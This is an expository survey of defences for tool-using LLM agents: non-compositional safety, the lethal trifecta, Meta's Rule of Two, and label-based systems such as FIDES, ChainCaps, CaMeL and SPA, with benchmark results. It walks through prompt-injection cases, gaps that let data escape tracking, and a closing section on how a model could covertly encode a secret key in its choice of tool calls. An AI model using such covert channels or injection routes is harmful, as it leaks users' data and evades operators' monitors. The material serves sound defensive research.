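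### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a small mathematical model of the problem. An agent starts with a set of capabilities *A*, here meaning things it can do rather than unforgeable tickets. A rule *S* → *T* means that an agent with every capability in *S* can obtain those in *T*. The *closure* of *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything the agent can obtain by applying the rules until nothing new appears. The agent is safe if cl(*A*) contains nothing forbidden.

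Let *u*<sub>1</sub> be reading the merger memo, *u*<sub>2</sub> publishing the notebook, and *f* publishing the memo, which is forbidden. The only rule is {*u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub>} → {*f*}. Then

- cl({*u*<sub>1</sub>}) = {*u*<sub>1</sub>},
- cl({*u*<sub>2</sub>}) = {*u*<sub>2</sub>},
- cl({*u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub>}) = {*u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub>, *f*}.

Two agents can each be safe while an agent with both sets of capabilities is not. This can happen only if some rule for gaining a new capability requires more than one existing capability. If every rule required just one, anything the combined agent could obtain would trace back to a single starting capability, and the agent that held that capability could have obtained the same thing alone. A diagram with arrows between pairs of tools therefore can't represent this danger unless it has extra points that stand for combinations.

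Spera presents the counterexample as deliberately minimal and acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Spera also examined 900 recorded tool sequences from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contain a step that needs several earlier results together. Such a step can be harmless. In Spera's example, a travel agent needs both a price and a visa check before it books a flight. Because these steps are common in ordinary work, an operator probably can't remove the danger by banning them.

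The model fits the merger memo well but leaves out some of what matters in the other cases. In the model, an agent keeps every capability it obtains, and the set of capabilities doesn't record how often the agent uses each one, so an agent that has issued one refund looks the same as an agent that has issued 400.

### Measuring joint risk

*Unsafe Only in Combination*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tries to measure how much danger comes from the combination itself. Its test, CCL-Bench, makes matched variants of existing security tests for agents, varying ingredients such as untrusted text, private data and a tool that can send data out. Because the variants otherwise match, a difference in attack success should come from the ingredients rather than the task.

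The protocol estimates whether the joint risk is *superadditive*, which means greater than the sum of the separate risks. Write *r* for the share of attacks that succeed, and *u*, *p* and *s* for the untrusted text, the private data and the sending tool. The risk is superadditive if

*r*(*ups*) > *r*(*u*) + *r*(*p*) + *r*(*s*).

As an invented example, suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time when an agent has only untrusted text, 0% when it has only private data, 1% when it has only a sending tool, and 30% when it has all three. The combination then adds 28 percentage points to the sum of the three separate rates.

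This doesn't yet show that all three ingredients are necessary, since two of them might account for the whole increase. Statisticians commonly separate these possibilities by also subtracting the effects of pairs:

*I* = *r*(*ups*) − *r*(*up*) − *r*(*us*) − *r*(*ps*) + *r*(*u*) + *r*(*p*) + *r*(*s*) − *r*(none).

Let *r*(none) = 0 and *r*(*up*) = *r*(*ps*) = 1%. If attacks that use untrusted text and a sending tool, but no private data, succeed 2% of the time, then *I* is 28 points and the danger depends on having all three. If they succeed 30% of the time, *I* is zero, and removing the private data would not help.

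The paper's defence, CAPSPLIT-IB, represents each dangerous combination as a *weighted hyperedge*. An ordinary edge in a network links two points, while a hyperedge can link any number, much as Spera's rules do. The weights let the shield treat some combinations as worse than others. When the agent requests an unsafe call, the shield looks for the least disruptive permissible change that would make it safe. With the merger memo, for instance, removing one note might be less disruptive than cancelling publication of the whole notebook.

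On tasks from three agent-security benchmarks (AgentDojo, InjecAgent and AgentDyn), the shield cut the attack success rate from 27.03% to 1.18%. The paper also reports that on tasks where the right action depends on context, agents did better with the shield than with defences based on data flow.

This is a large improvement, but an attacker may get more than one try. If each attempt independently had a 1.18% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be about 70%. The paper mainly studies planted instructions, so we can infer little from its result about an agent that repeats a refund by mistake.

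### Rules that forbid combinations of powers

Most operators will not estimate interactions for every set of tools. Two popular rules of thumb instead tell them which powers not to combine.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes such an agent fetch the private data and send it out. Willison counts loading an image or giving the user a link to click as external communication, because the web address can carry data out, as with `fetch_url`. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in security, and advises users who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta.

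Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three of Meta's properties must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Property C is broader than the external communication in Willison's trifecta. If a planted instruction makes an agent delete its user's inbox, no data leaves, so the agent may not have the trifecta, but it does have all three of Meta's properties.

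Both rules work by breaking an attack that needs three powers. Many harmful combinations need fewer, as the following cases show.

| Harm | Powers needed | Does avoiding the trifecta prevent it? | Does the Rule of Two require supervision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text makes the agent email private data to an attacker | A, B, C | Yes | Yes |
| Planted text makes the agent delete the user's inbox | A, B, C | No | Yes |
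| The agent copies the merger memo into a notebook and publishes it | B, C | No | No |
| The agent shares a folder and then saves the pay file in it | B, C | No | No |
| The agent deletes both copies of a public photo archive | C | No | No |
| The agent repeats a £50 refund 400 times | B, C | No | No |
| The agent posts ten thousand comments on a public forum | C | No | No |
| The agent gives out two averages that reveal Priya's salary | B, C | No | No |
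| The agent works out a stranger's address from public web pages and tells its user | A | No | No |

The original salary agent has all three powers because it reads a public web page, so both rules would flag it, though partly by luck. If the agent compared this year's pay with last year's instead of using the web page, it would have only B and C but could still email the salaries to outsiders.

Neither rule is meant to prevent all of these harms. Willison's is about data theft. Meta warns that its rule does not sufficiently protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and also recommends least privilege. An agent that follows one of the rules may therefore still be unsafe.

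The Rule of Two has been criticised even as a defence against planted text. Meta argues that if an agent has A and C but no access to anything sensitive, an injection will have "no meaningful impact". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objects that untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm without private data. He seems to be right, because one of Meta's examples of this configuration is a research assistant that fills in forms and sends many requests to arbitrary websites. A planted instruction could make it flood one of those sites. Meta's main example is an agent in a test environment, where a bad action may not matter.

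Checking each session separately leaves another gap. Suppose an agent reads the web on Monday and saves what it finds in a notebook, which uses A and C. On Tuesday, in a new session, it reads the notebook and the company's files and sends an email. If the operator trusts the notebook because it belongs to the company, Tuesday's session uses only B and C. But an instruction planted on a web page the agent read on Monday can now reach an agent with access to private data and email. Meta suggests filtering an agent's inputs by author, which would stop this if the notebook recorded that a stranger had written the text.

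## Tracking data from source to sink

A monitor that checks only the request to publish a notebook can't detect that the notebook contains the merger memo. Information-flow control solves this by making labels follow the data whenever the agent copies, mixes or rewrites it. Before a call sends or changes anything, the monitor compares the labels with what the call would do. This requires one rule for where labeled data may go and another for labeling data made from other data.

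### Denning's lattice

The computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a model with both rules in 1976, and designers of agent defences still build on it. The model has a set of labels and a relation "may flow to", written ⊑. If ℓ<sub>1</sub> ⊑ ℓ<sub>2</sub>, data with label ℓ<sub>1</sub> may go to a place with label ℓ<sub>2</sub>. In the simplest version the labels are "public" and "secret", and public ⊑ secret. A program may then copy public data into a secret file, but may not copy secret data into a public file.

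A label can also be the set of people who may read the data. Data with readers *S* may flow to a place with readers *R* only if everyone in *R* is also in *S*. Otherwise, someone who isn't allowed to read the data would gain access to it. Smaller sets are more restrictive and come higher in the order, which runs from "everyone" at the bottom to "nobody" at the top.

Data made from two sources takes the *join* of their labels, written ℓ<sub>1</sub> ⊔ ℓ<sub>2</sub>. This is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Costa and colleagues give an example in which one document is readable by {*A*, *B*, *C*} and another by {*B*, *C*, *D*}. *A* may not read the second document and *D* may not read the first, so neither may read a mixture of the two. The mixture's readers must belong to both sets, and the largest group that qualifies is the intersection:

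{*A*, *B*, *C*} ⊔ {*B*, *C*, *D*} = {*A*, *B*, *C*} ∩ {*B*, *C*, *D*} = {*B*, *C*}.

The label {*B*} would also be safe, but it would needlessly exclude *C*. An order in which every pair of labels has a join is called a join-semilattice. A lattice also has the opposite operation, the meet, which Costa and colleagues don't need.

The order in which an agent mixes its data doesn't affect the join, and adding data either leaves the label unchanged or makes it more restrictive. An agent therefore can't remove a restriction by passing data through more tools. If the notebook contains the merger memo and a public draft, only the directors may read it. Publishing the notebook would let everyone read it, so the monitor blocks it.

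An integrity label is the set of people who may have influenced the data, and the join is the union. If *A*, *B* and *C* can write to one document and *B*, *C* and *D* can write to another, any of the four may have influenced a mixture of the two. Mixing data therefore enlarges the set of possible writers, whereas under confidentiality it shrinks the set of readers. In the two-label version, trusted ⊑ untrusted, so trusted data may go anywhere, but untrusted data may not go where the policy requires trusted data.

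A full label records both whether data is trusted and who may read it, so the summary of the salary spreadsheet and the benchmark page is labeled untrusted and readable only by the pay team.

### What label should a model's output have?

In an ordinary program, the line `total = a + b` shows that the total depends on `a` and `b`. A language model provides no such record of what its output depends on. After reading the salaries, it might write the subject line "Pay review: urgent" because of one figure in the spreadsheet, without copying any part of that figure. Asking the model which documents it used would be unreliable, because planted text could dictate the answer.

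Costa and colleagues therefore give a model's output the join of the labels of everything in its context, including the tool descriptions. Garby, Gordon and Sands adopt the same rule in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (2026), using a small programming language for agents in which a conversation's label is an upper bound on the labels of all the messages sent in it. Under this rule, everything the model writes is untrusted once an untrusted web page enters its context. If the salaries enter the context, only the pay team may read what the model writes afterward, even an invitation to lunch.

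The rule is safe but often stricter than necessary. Costa and colleagues mention a more permissive method, by Siddiqui and others, which searches for a smaller set of messages that leads the model to a similar response. The software then regenerates the response from those messages alone, so the response needs only their labels.

### How FIDES works

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built these ideas into an agent called FIDES. A simpler agent that they use for comparison shows how labels move through the loop:

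1. The software labels the user's request and the operator's instructions as trusted and public.
2. When a tool returns data, the software adds the data to the context and joins its label to the context's label.
3. When the model requests a call, the call and its arguments take the context's label.
4. A policy check compares these labels with the rules for that tool. The call runs only if it passes.
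5. The result takes the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read.

The paper gives two basic rules for the policy check. The *consequential-action rule* allows a call that matters, such as a payment, only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The *recipient rule* lets a call send data only to people already allowed to read it.

Suppose the benchmark page contains an instruction to email the salary table to a stranger. Once the page enters the context, the context becomes untrusted, so the consequential-action rule blocks every email the model requests from then on. With only the recipient rule, the attacker could still make the agent send emails, but they could not contain data that their recipients may not read.

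This simpler agent is hard to use because after one message from a stranger, it can't take consequential actions for the rest of the task. FIDES avoids much of this problem by hiding data from the planner, the model that chooses the calls. If a tool result has a more restrictive label than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. It can do this field by field, so the planner might see when an email arrived but not its text.

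The planner can still use data that is hidden from it. To forward three emails, it requests `send_message(to=user, message=#read_emails_0)`, and the software inserts the emails just before the call runs. The message is untrusted, but no untrusted text has influenced the decision to send it or the choice of recipient. An operator can write a policy that allows this combination.

Some tasks require a model to read the hidden data. To summarize the data, FIDES passes the variable to an isolated second model that has no tools, and stores its answer in a new variable. The answer's label is the join of the labels of the context and of every variable the isolated model read. Planted text may still ruin the summary, for example with an instruction to return an empty one, but the isolated model can't request a tool call.

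If the next step depends on the data's contents, the planner can open the variable, and the context then takes on the variable's label. FIDES makes an exception for very short answers. Its guarantee does not cover what an outsider can infer from which calls the planner makes.

### The salary task in FIDES

With hiding switched on for both confidentiality and integrity, the salary task runs as follows.

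| Call | Where the result goes | Who may have influenced it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file("salaries.xlsx")` | `#pay` | Trusted sources only | Pay team |
| `fetch_url(benchmark page)` | `#market` | Strangers | Everyone |
| Isolated model summarises `#pay` and `#market` | `#summary` | Strangers | Pay team |
| `send_email(distribution list, #summary)` | Blocked | | |

The recipient rule blocks the email because the distribution list includes people outside the pay team. The rule applies whether the summary quotes salaries or paraphrases them.

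Hiding the salaries also makes the web request possible. In the simpler agent, the salaries would already be in the context when the model wrote the web address. Only the pay team would therefore be allowed to read the address, and sending it to an outside website would break the recipient rule. In FIDES, the planner writes the address without the salaries in its context.

If everyone on the distribution list belonged to the pay team, the email would satisfy the recipient rule. It would still break the strict consequential-action rule, because a stranger's web page influenced the summary. To let the email go out, an operator has to limit the trust check to the call and the recipients, and accept that a stranger may have influenced the text.

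The choice of policy can also undo the protection. In their tests, Costa and colleagues let `send_email` break the recipient rule if the call came from a trusted context, because they assumed such a disclosure was intentional. Under that policy, FIDES would have emailed the salaries to the outsiders, since the planner's context contained only trusted text when it made the call.

### The AgentDojo test

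Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. The version they used has 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals. They paired each task with every attack goal in the same environment and planted instructions written by an attacker who knows which tools the agent has. Most tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the results are averages over five runs.

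Without policy checks, the benchmark counted 160 successful attacks on a basic agent. Costa and colleagues inspected these by hand and judged 152 to be real, excluding cases such as an attack that only made the agent recommend a hotel. With policy checks, no real attack succeeded against the basic agent or FIDES. Without the checks, FIDES allowed 21, because the planner could open untrusted variables and then continue as normal.

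The zero depends on how they labeled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every place an attack could appear. An operator has to label real data without knowing where an attacker will write. The test is therefore good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't measure how often an operator would get them right.

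The checks also stopped agents from finishing legitimate tasks. With GPT-4o and no attack, the agents completed these percentages of the user tasks:

| Agent | Policy checks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic | On | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES | Off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES | On | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

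Averaged equally across the four environments, the basic agent completes 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completes 50% with checks. Hiding data in variables therefore recovers only some of the tasks lost to the checks. On the travel tasks, FIDES does worse than the basic agent with checks. Many travel tools may run in an untrusted context as long as they don't break the recipient rule, so the basic agent loses little there, while FIDES relies on variables, which GPT-4o often handles badly.

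A better model narrows the gap. With o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers, FIDES with checks completes about 61% of tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected basic agent. Both models are old by now, so a current one might do better. But some of the failures are intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, and an agent that did so could also follow an attacker's instructions.

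### Labels that list permitted sinks

A reader label is awkward when the same data may go to some tools but not others. For example, an operator might let an agent display a figure and save it in one folder, but not send it in a web request. ChainCaps, the system Jiang and colleagues propose, gives each value a *budget*, which is the set of sinks it may still reach. Each entry in the budget combines an operation with a scope, such as writing files in one folder or sending requests to addresses with a given prefix. Permission for a scope covers everything inside it.

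The operator writes a description of each tool, called a *manifest*. For data from each source *o*, the manifests set an initial budget Init(*o*). For each tool *t*, they also set a limit Pass(*t*) on the budget of anything the tool returns. If *t* turns the values *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>k</sub> into a new value *y*, the budget of *y* is

*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*<sub>k</sub>).

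In the salary task, an operator might choose these budgets:

- salaries: {show to the user, email the pay team}
- benchmarks: {show to the user, email the pay team, email the distribution list, post on the website}

If the summarising tool adds no limit, the summary's budget is {show to the user, email the pay team}. The user can read the summary on screen, but the agent can't send it to the distribution list.

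Before a tool call that has an effect, ChainCaps works out the permission Req(*t*, *a*) that tool *t* needs when its arguments are *a*. It allows the call only if this permission is in the budget of every value that contributed to the arguments. ChainCaps also gives the model's context a budget, for the same reason that FIDES gives it a label. It intersects the context's budget with that of each value the model reads, and applies the result to whatever the model writes. When Jiang and colleagues removed the context's budget, the share of attacks blocked on recorded runs fell by 7 percentage points.

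These rules lead to a theorem that Jiang and colleagues call *non-amplification*. Suppose ChainCaps allows a call without a special exemption from the operator. Then

Req(*t*, *a*) ∈ Init(*o*) for every source *o* that contributed to the arguments.

An agent can't combine tools to send data to a sink that was closed from the start to any of the data's sources.

In the proof, a value that comes directly from a source has that source's initial budget. Each tool intersects the budgets of its inputs, so its output can't have a permission that any input lacked. This holds at every tool in the chain, so the budget of data reaching a sink lies inside the initial budget of every source that contributed to it. ChainCaps allowed the call because Req(*t*, *a*) was in this final budget, so it must also have been in all the initial ones.

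Budgets can also protect integrity. If the budget for web pages leaves out running commands, the agent may read a patch it finds online but not run it.

Jiang and colleagues argue that budgets are more natural than ordinary labels. With *m* independent sinks, there are 2<sup>m</sup> possible sets of permitted sinks. A system with one plain label per value would need 2<sup>m</sup> labels to distinguish them, whereas a budget needs only *m* yes-or-no entries. They accept that richer label systems can express the same policies. The reader sets that Costa and colleagues use are already richer than a scale from public to secret, so the argument is stronger against that scale than against FIDES. In a comparison on recorded attack runs with GPT-5.1, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% and a stand-in for FIDES blocked 16.1%. The stand-in used plain labels and was not the full system, so this result is also stronger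 evidence against plain labels than against FIDES.

### How well ChainCaps worked

Jiang and colleagues wrote 82 tasks, 56 of them attacks and 26 legitimate work, and ran each three times on five models (GPT-5.1, Qwen 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6). ChainCaps reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from between 25% and 68%, depending on the model, to between 0% and 4.8%, or at most about 8 of 168 attempts. The agents still completed 96% to 100% of the legitimate work.

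Jiang and colleagues chose tasks that concentrate on dangerous combinations of tools, so the figures without ChainCaps don't estimate how often ordinary agents leak data. The drop is more informative, but it comes from manifests that experts had written. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues varied the quality of the manifests:

| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
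| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

The percentages for blocked attacks match 11, 10 and 3 out of 11, so this test may have been small. Even so, the difference is large. The naive manifests did worse on both measures, letting through most of the attacks and blocking half the legitimate work. The checklist result is encouraging because most operators could follow a checklist more easily than hire an expert.

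The theorem's guarantee depends on a correct manifest. If the operator forgets to exclude outside email from the budget for salaries, then Init(salaries) contains outside email and the theorem doesn't rule out the leak. The theorem also assumes that tools behave as described and that ChainCaps can observe the data moving. ChainCaps is a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and reads the messages they exchange. It can't track data inside a command line. An agent that saves downloaded text as a script and runs it later, or pipes data from one command to another, can break the link between the data and its budget. Most of the attacks that still succeeded were of this type or relied on planted instructions.

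### Fixing the plan before reading the data

In FIDES, the planner chooses each call after seeing what has happened so far, so the software has to control what the planner sees. Another approach has the model plan the whole task before it reads any untrusted data. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The agent plans to read the calendar and then email John Doe. A malicious calendar entry may corrupt the text of the email, but it can't change the recipient, which the plan has already fixed.

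Willison had proposed a related design, the *dual-LLM pattern*, in April 2023. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and selects which tools to use, but never receives untrusted content. A *quarantined* model reads that content but has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as `$VAR1`, and the privileged model can have the software display `$VAR1` to the user without receiving its contents. The isolated model in FIDES is based on this separation.

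The pattern prevents planted text from adding a call, but not from corrupting the values that the planned calls use. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a short plan that amounts to this:

1. Read the messages in the general channel.
2. Have the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them.
3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

Suppose an attacker has posted "Bob's new address is bob@attacker.example" in the channel. The agent follows the plan exactly and sends the message to the attacker. The post doesn't have to look like an instruction for this to work.

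A fixed plan can also be harmful without an attacker. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, illustrates this by comparing an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan but whose model never obeys planted text. The agent is *relatively secure* if it leaks only what the reference agent could also leak. Suppose a user lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If a planted instruction makes the agent send the calendar, Dongol doesn't count this as a leak, because a genuine request would reveal the same information. It would be a leak if the instruction also made the agent send a password-reset code. By this standard, the email to the distribution list isn't a leak either, because the plan sends out the salaries with or without an attacker.

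### CaMeL

Researchers at Google DeepMind combined a fixed plan with labels in CaMeL (2025). According to Nikolaou and colleagues, its privileged model writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and consults the quarantined model when the program needs information from untrusted text. Every value has tags that record where it came from (*Sources*) and who may read it (*Readers*). The researchers call these tags capabilities, but they are labels on data rather than Hardy's unforgeable tickets.

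Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, an ordinary Python function that examines the tool, the arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. For the message to Bob, an operator could write a policy that denies any recipient whose address came from an untrusted source. For the salary summary, a policy could deny any recipient who isn't among the Readers.

The tags matter even when the plan is correct. In Dongol's model of the dual-LLM pattern, the attacker can choose how the quarantined model's answer depends on everything in the query, including secrets. So a sentence planted on the benchmark page could make the quarantined model spell out individual salaries in the first letters of the summary. Because the summary was made from the spreadsheet, its Readers would still be only the pay team, and a policy that checks Readers would keep it from outsiders.

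Policies written as code can express almost any condition on a call, but the operator has to get each one right. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) point out that CaMeL's security depends on many separate policies being correct and complete, whereas a lattice applies one rule everywhere. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policies halves the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that it completes. They also describe how secrets can escape CaMeL's tracking through a branch that the program does not take or through repeated retries of a blocked program.

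Labels can get lost when one agent passes work to another. If the first agent puts text from a web page into a written request, the second agent's privileged model reads that text as part of its instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to prevent this. Agents pass untrusted values separately from the instructions, with their labels attached, and the receiving agent's privileged model never sees the values. Each agent can then enforce the same policy on data from another agent.

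### SPA

CaMeL checks each call when the program reaches it, whereas SPA, which Girrens and Wang published in August 2026, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. The planner writes the plan in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query a quarantined model, display something, choose between branches, and repeat. Steps can't contain arithmetic or other computation, so a checker can determine which values each step depends on.

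The checker goes through the plan in order and calculates the label of each result from the labels of its inputs and of any condition that determines whether the step runs. If a plan sends an email only when salaries have risen, the email is as confidential as the salaries, even if its text is fixed in advance. If any tool would receive data that is too confidential or not trusted enough, SPA rejects the plan. The planner gets no second attempt, so it can't keep adjusting an unsafe plan until the checker accepts it.

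SPA would therefore reject the salary plan before opening the spreadsheet, provided that the operator had barred confidential data from the email tool. But SPA applies this limit to the whole tool rather than to each recipient, so the operator would need a separate tool for internal email to allow salary emails within the pay team.

The system is designed for agents that remember earlier requests. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and keep its details. An attacker has put a false account number in the invoice. On Tuesday the user says, "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". An agent that trusts its own notes would pay the attacker. Similarly, an agent can follow Meta's Rule of Two in each session and still act on text planted the day before.

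SPA stores the invoice details with their label. On Tuesday the planner sees only a description of the stored details, such as their format and the request that produced them. The plan can retrieve the details, but they keep their label, so the checker rejects a payment to an untrusted account number. It would also reject a payment to the genuine account, because that number came from an outside document too.

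Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. With the fixed plan alone, 0.4% of 949 attacks succeeded, all in a single banking task. With label checks added, none succeeded, but the agent completed only 29.0% of legitimate tasks, down from 53.0%. This was mostly because the checker rejected plans that passed untrusted tool results to tools that require trusted input. About 53% of runs ended in such a rejection.

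The label checks prevented only four attacks and reduced the completed work by almost half, but the benchmark rarely tests what the labels are for. Its attacks are mainly planted instructions, which a fixed plan already ignores. The labels are meant to stop attacks such as a false account number that the plan uses exactly as intended.

Girrens and Wang also split the AgentDojo tasks into conversations of two to five requests, so that later requests depend on stored results. Label checks lowered task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%, while attack success went from 0.3% to 0.2%. They acknowledge that their attack is a weak test of instructions or values that lie dormant in memory. The agent with label checks retrieved the right stored result in 89.9% of the cases where one existed, although its planner could see only descriptions of the results. Hiding stored data from the planner therefore seems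 to reduce the agent's usefulness much less than refusing to act on that data.

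## Information carried by the choice of action

Suppose the salary agent reads the spreadsheet and then fetches one of two public web pages. It picks a guide to hiring if the pay budget has grown and a guide to redundancies if it has shrunk. Neither request contains any text from the spreadsheet, but the website's owner can still work out which way the budget moved.

This is an *implicit flow*, meaning information that an observer gets from seeing which action a program took, or that it took none. An *explicit flow* is data that the program copies or transforms into an output, like the salaries in the email. Labels that follow copied data control explicit flows. Controlling implicit flows requires a stronger property, and enforcing it blocks many useful calls.

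### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives the standard definition of *noninterference*. A system whose users have either high or low clearance satisfies it if removing all the commands of high users changes nothing that low users observe. For an agent, this means that changing the secret inputs changes nothing an outsider can observe. The research institute SRI, whose computer scientists developed the theory, says it became a formal basis for military systems that hold data at several levels of secrecy.

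Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, write the definition as a condition on *T*, the set of all runs that a deterministic system can produce:

for every *t* ∈ *T* there is a *t*′ ∈ *T* such that high(*t*′) = ∅ and low(*t*′) = low(*t*).

Here high(*t*) is the sequence of secret inputs in run *t*, and low(*t*) is the sequence of inputs and outputs that low users can see. The condition compares each run with another run of the same system. A small example shows why it has to. Suppose an agent reads whether pay has risen and then sends an outsider one of two messages. There are four possible runs:

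| | Agent writes "no news" | Agent writes "ask HR" |
|---|---|---|
| Pay rose | Run 1 | Run 2 |
| Pay did not rise | Run 3 | Run 4 |

An agent that always writes "no news" can produce runs 1 and 3, and one that always writes "ask HR" can produce runs 2 and 4. Neither leaks anything. An agent that writes "ask HR" exactly when pay rose can produce runs 2 and 3, and its message reveals whether pay rose. If a rule checks each run separately and accepts both harmless agents, it accepts all four runs, so it also accepts the agent that leaks.

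Clarkson and Schneider call a rule about single runs a *trace property*. It is a set *P* of acceptable runs, and a system whose set of runs is *T* satisfies it if *T* ⊆ *P*. A *hyperproperty* is a set **H** of acceptable systems, and a system satisfies it if *T* ∈ **H**. Hyperproperties can also express requirements unrelated to security, such as a limit on the average response time over all runs. Whether one slow run is acceptable under that limit depends on how fast the others are. Every information-flow policy that Clarkson and Schneider examined was a hyperproperty and not a trace property. They don't claim that this holds for all such policies, because no definition of an information-flow policy is universally accepted.

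A monitor that sees only one run therefore can't detect the leak, but a tester who runs the agent twice might. If a deterministic agent gets the same public inputs with two different spreadsheets and makes different public calls, the tester knows that it leaks. Most agents sample their answers at random, so a tester would have to run the agent many times with each spreadsheet and compare how often it makes each call. Even then, the tester could miss a leak that occurs only with other spreadsheets.

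### Random choices and connected systems

Researchers extended noninterference to systems that can behave in several ways on the same input. One extension, *generalized noninterference*, requires that for any two runs *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub>, the system also has a run with the secret inputs of *t*<sub>1</sub> and the public events of *t*<sub>2</sub>. Whatever an outsider sees could therefore have happened with any of the possible secret inputs.

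A useful guarantee for a language-model agent has to cover the probabilities of its actions, not just which actions are possible. Suppose that 99% of the time the agent fetches the guide that matches the budget, and 1% of the time it fetches the other one. Both requests are possible whichever way the budget moved, so the agent satisfies generalized noninterference, but the website's owner can still guess the direction from a single request and be right 99% of the time. Clarkson and Schneider give a related example of a specification that lets a system output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs don't depend on the secret, but a system that always outputs the secret bit also meets the specification, and it leaks the secret.

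Daryl McCullough found another weakness in generalized noninterference in the 1980s. Two systems that each satisfy it can violate it when connected. In an example similar to his, two agents handle confidential messages, and at the end of the day each publicly announces whether it handled an odd or even number. Each agent sends a random number of messages, so its announcement alone reveals nothing about how many it received.

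Now suppose the two agents write only to each other, and a director also writes to the first one. Every message between the agents adds one to both counts, so only the director's messages can make the announcements differ. If one agent announces "odd" and the other "even", an outsider knows that the director wrote at least once. So an operator who has shown that each agent is secure by this definition can't conclude that the pair is secure.

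### What explicit secrecy covers

Costa and colleagues chose a weaker property for the tracking that FIDES relies on. They model everything that tools can read or write as a datastore *d*, in which each item is public or secret. Two datastores are *low-equivalent*, written *d*<sub>1</sub> =<sub>L</sub> *d*<sub>2</sub>, if their public items are the same. As the agent runs, a function *g* records the combined effect of its calls on the datastore. The agent satisfies *explicit secrecy* if, whenever a run that starts from *d*<sub>1</sub> has effect *g*,

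*g*(*d*<sub>1</sub>) =<sub>L</sub> *g*(*d*<sub>2</sub>) for every *d*<sub>2</sub> =<sub>L</sub> *d*<sub>1</sub>.

In the salary example, we could check this as follows:

1. Run the agent on the real spreadsheet and write down the calls it makes.
2. Put different salaries in the spreadsheet and leave everything public as it was.
3. Repeat the calls from the list, without asking the model again.
4. Compare the public items after the two runs.

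If the agent copied the spreadsheet to a public folder, the folder's contents differ and the agent fails the test. If the agent fetched the guide to redundancies, repeating the call fetches the same guide, so the agent passes. A test for noninterference would instead ask the model again in step 3. With a larger pay budget, the agent would then fetch the guide to hiring and fail.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can see the sequence of calls may still infer "limited information" from the agent's decisions. They stopped at explicit secrecy because they think noninterference would be too restrictive. Enforcing noninterference would essentially block every call that may change something public once the agent has made a call that may read something secret. This is Schneider's ban on sending after reading, and the only improvement is that reading public data, such as a lunch menu,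 no longer triggers it. Costa and colleagues also point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones, enforce only explicit secrecy.

That choice is reasonable when defending against an attacker who wants an agent to copy a document into an email, but it is less reassuring if the model itself might leak information deliberately.

### How much a choice can carry

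Suppose a website publishes eight news feeds and the operator gives the agent a separate tool for each, with no arguments. The recipient rule in FIDES checks the labels of a call's arguments, and these calls have none. (If there were a single tool that took the feed's name as an argument, the rule would block the call, because the model would have written the name after reading a secret.)

If a model can request any of eight feeds, each request can carry log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits. A model with a cryptographic key in its context can let the first feed stand for 000, the second for 001, and so on. It would then encode a key that begins 011100 by requesting the fourth feed and then the fifth. There are 8<sup>n</sup> = 2<sup>3n</sup> possible sequences of *n* requests, so *n* requests can carry 3*n* bits. A 128-bit key therefore takes 43 requests, since 42 carry only 126 bits. In general, if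 the model has *k* choices each time, a secret of *b* bits takes *b* / log<sub>2</sub> *k* calls, rounded up.

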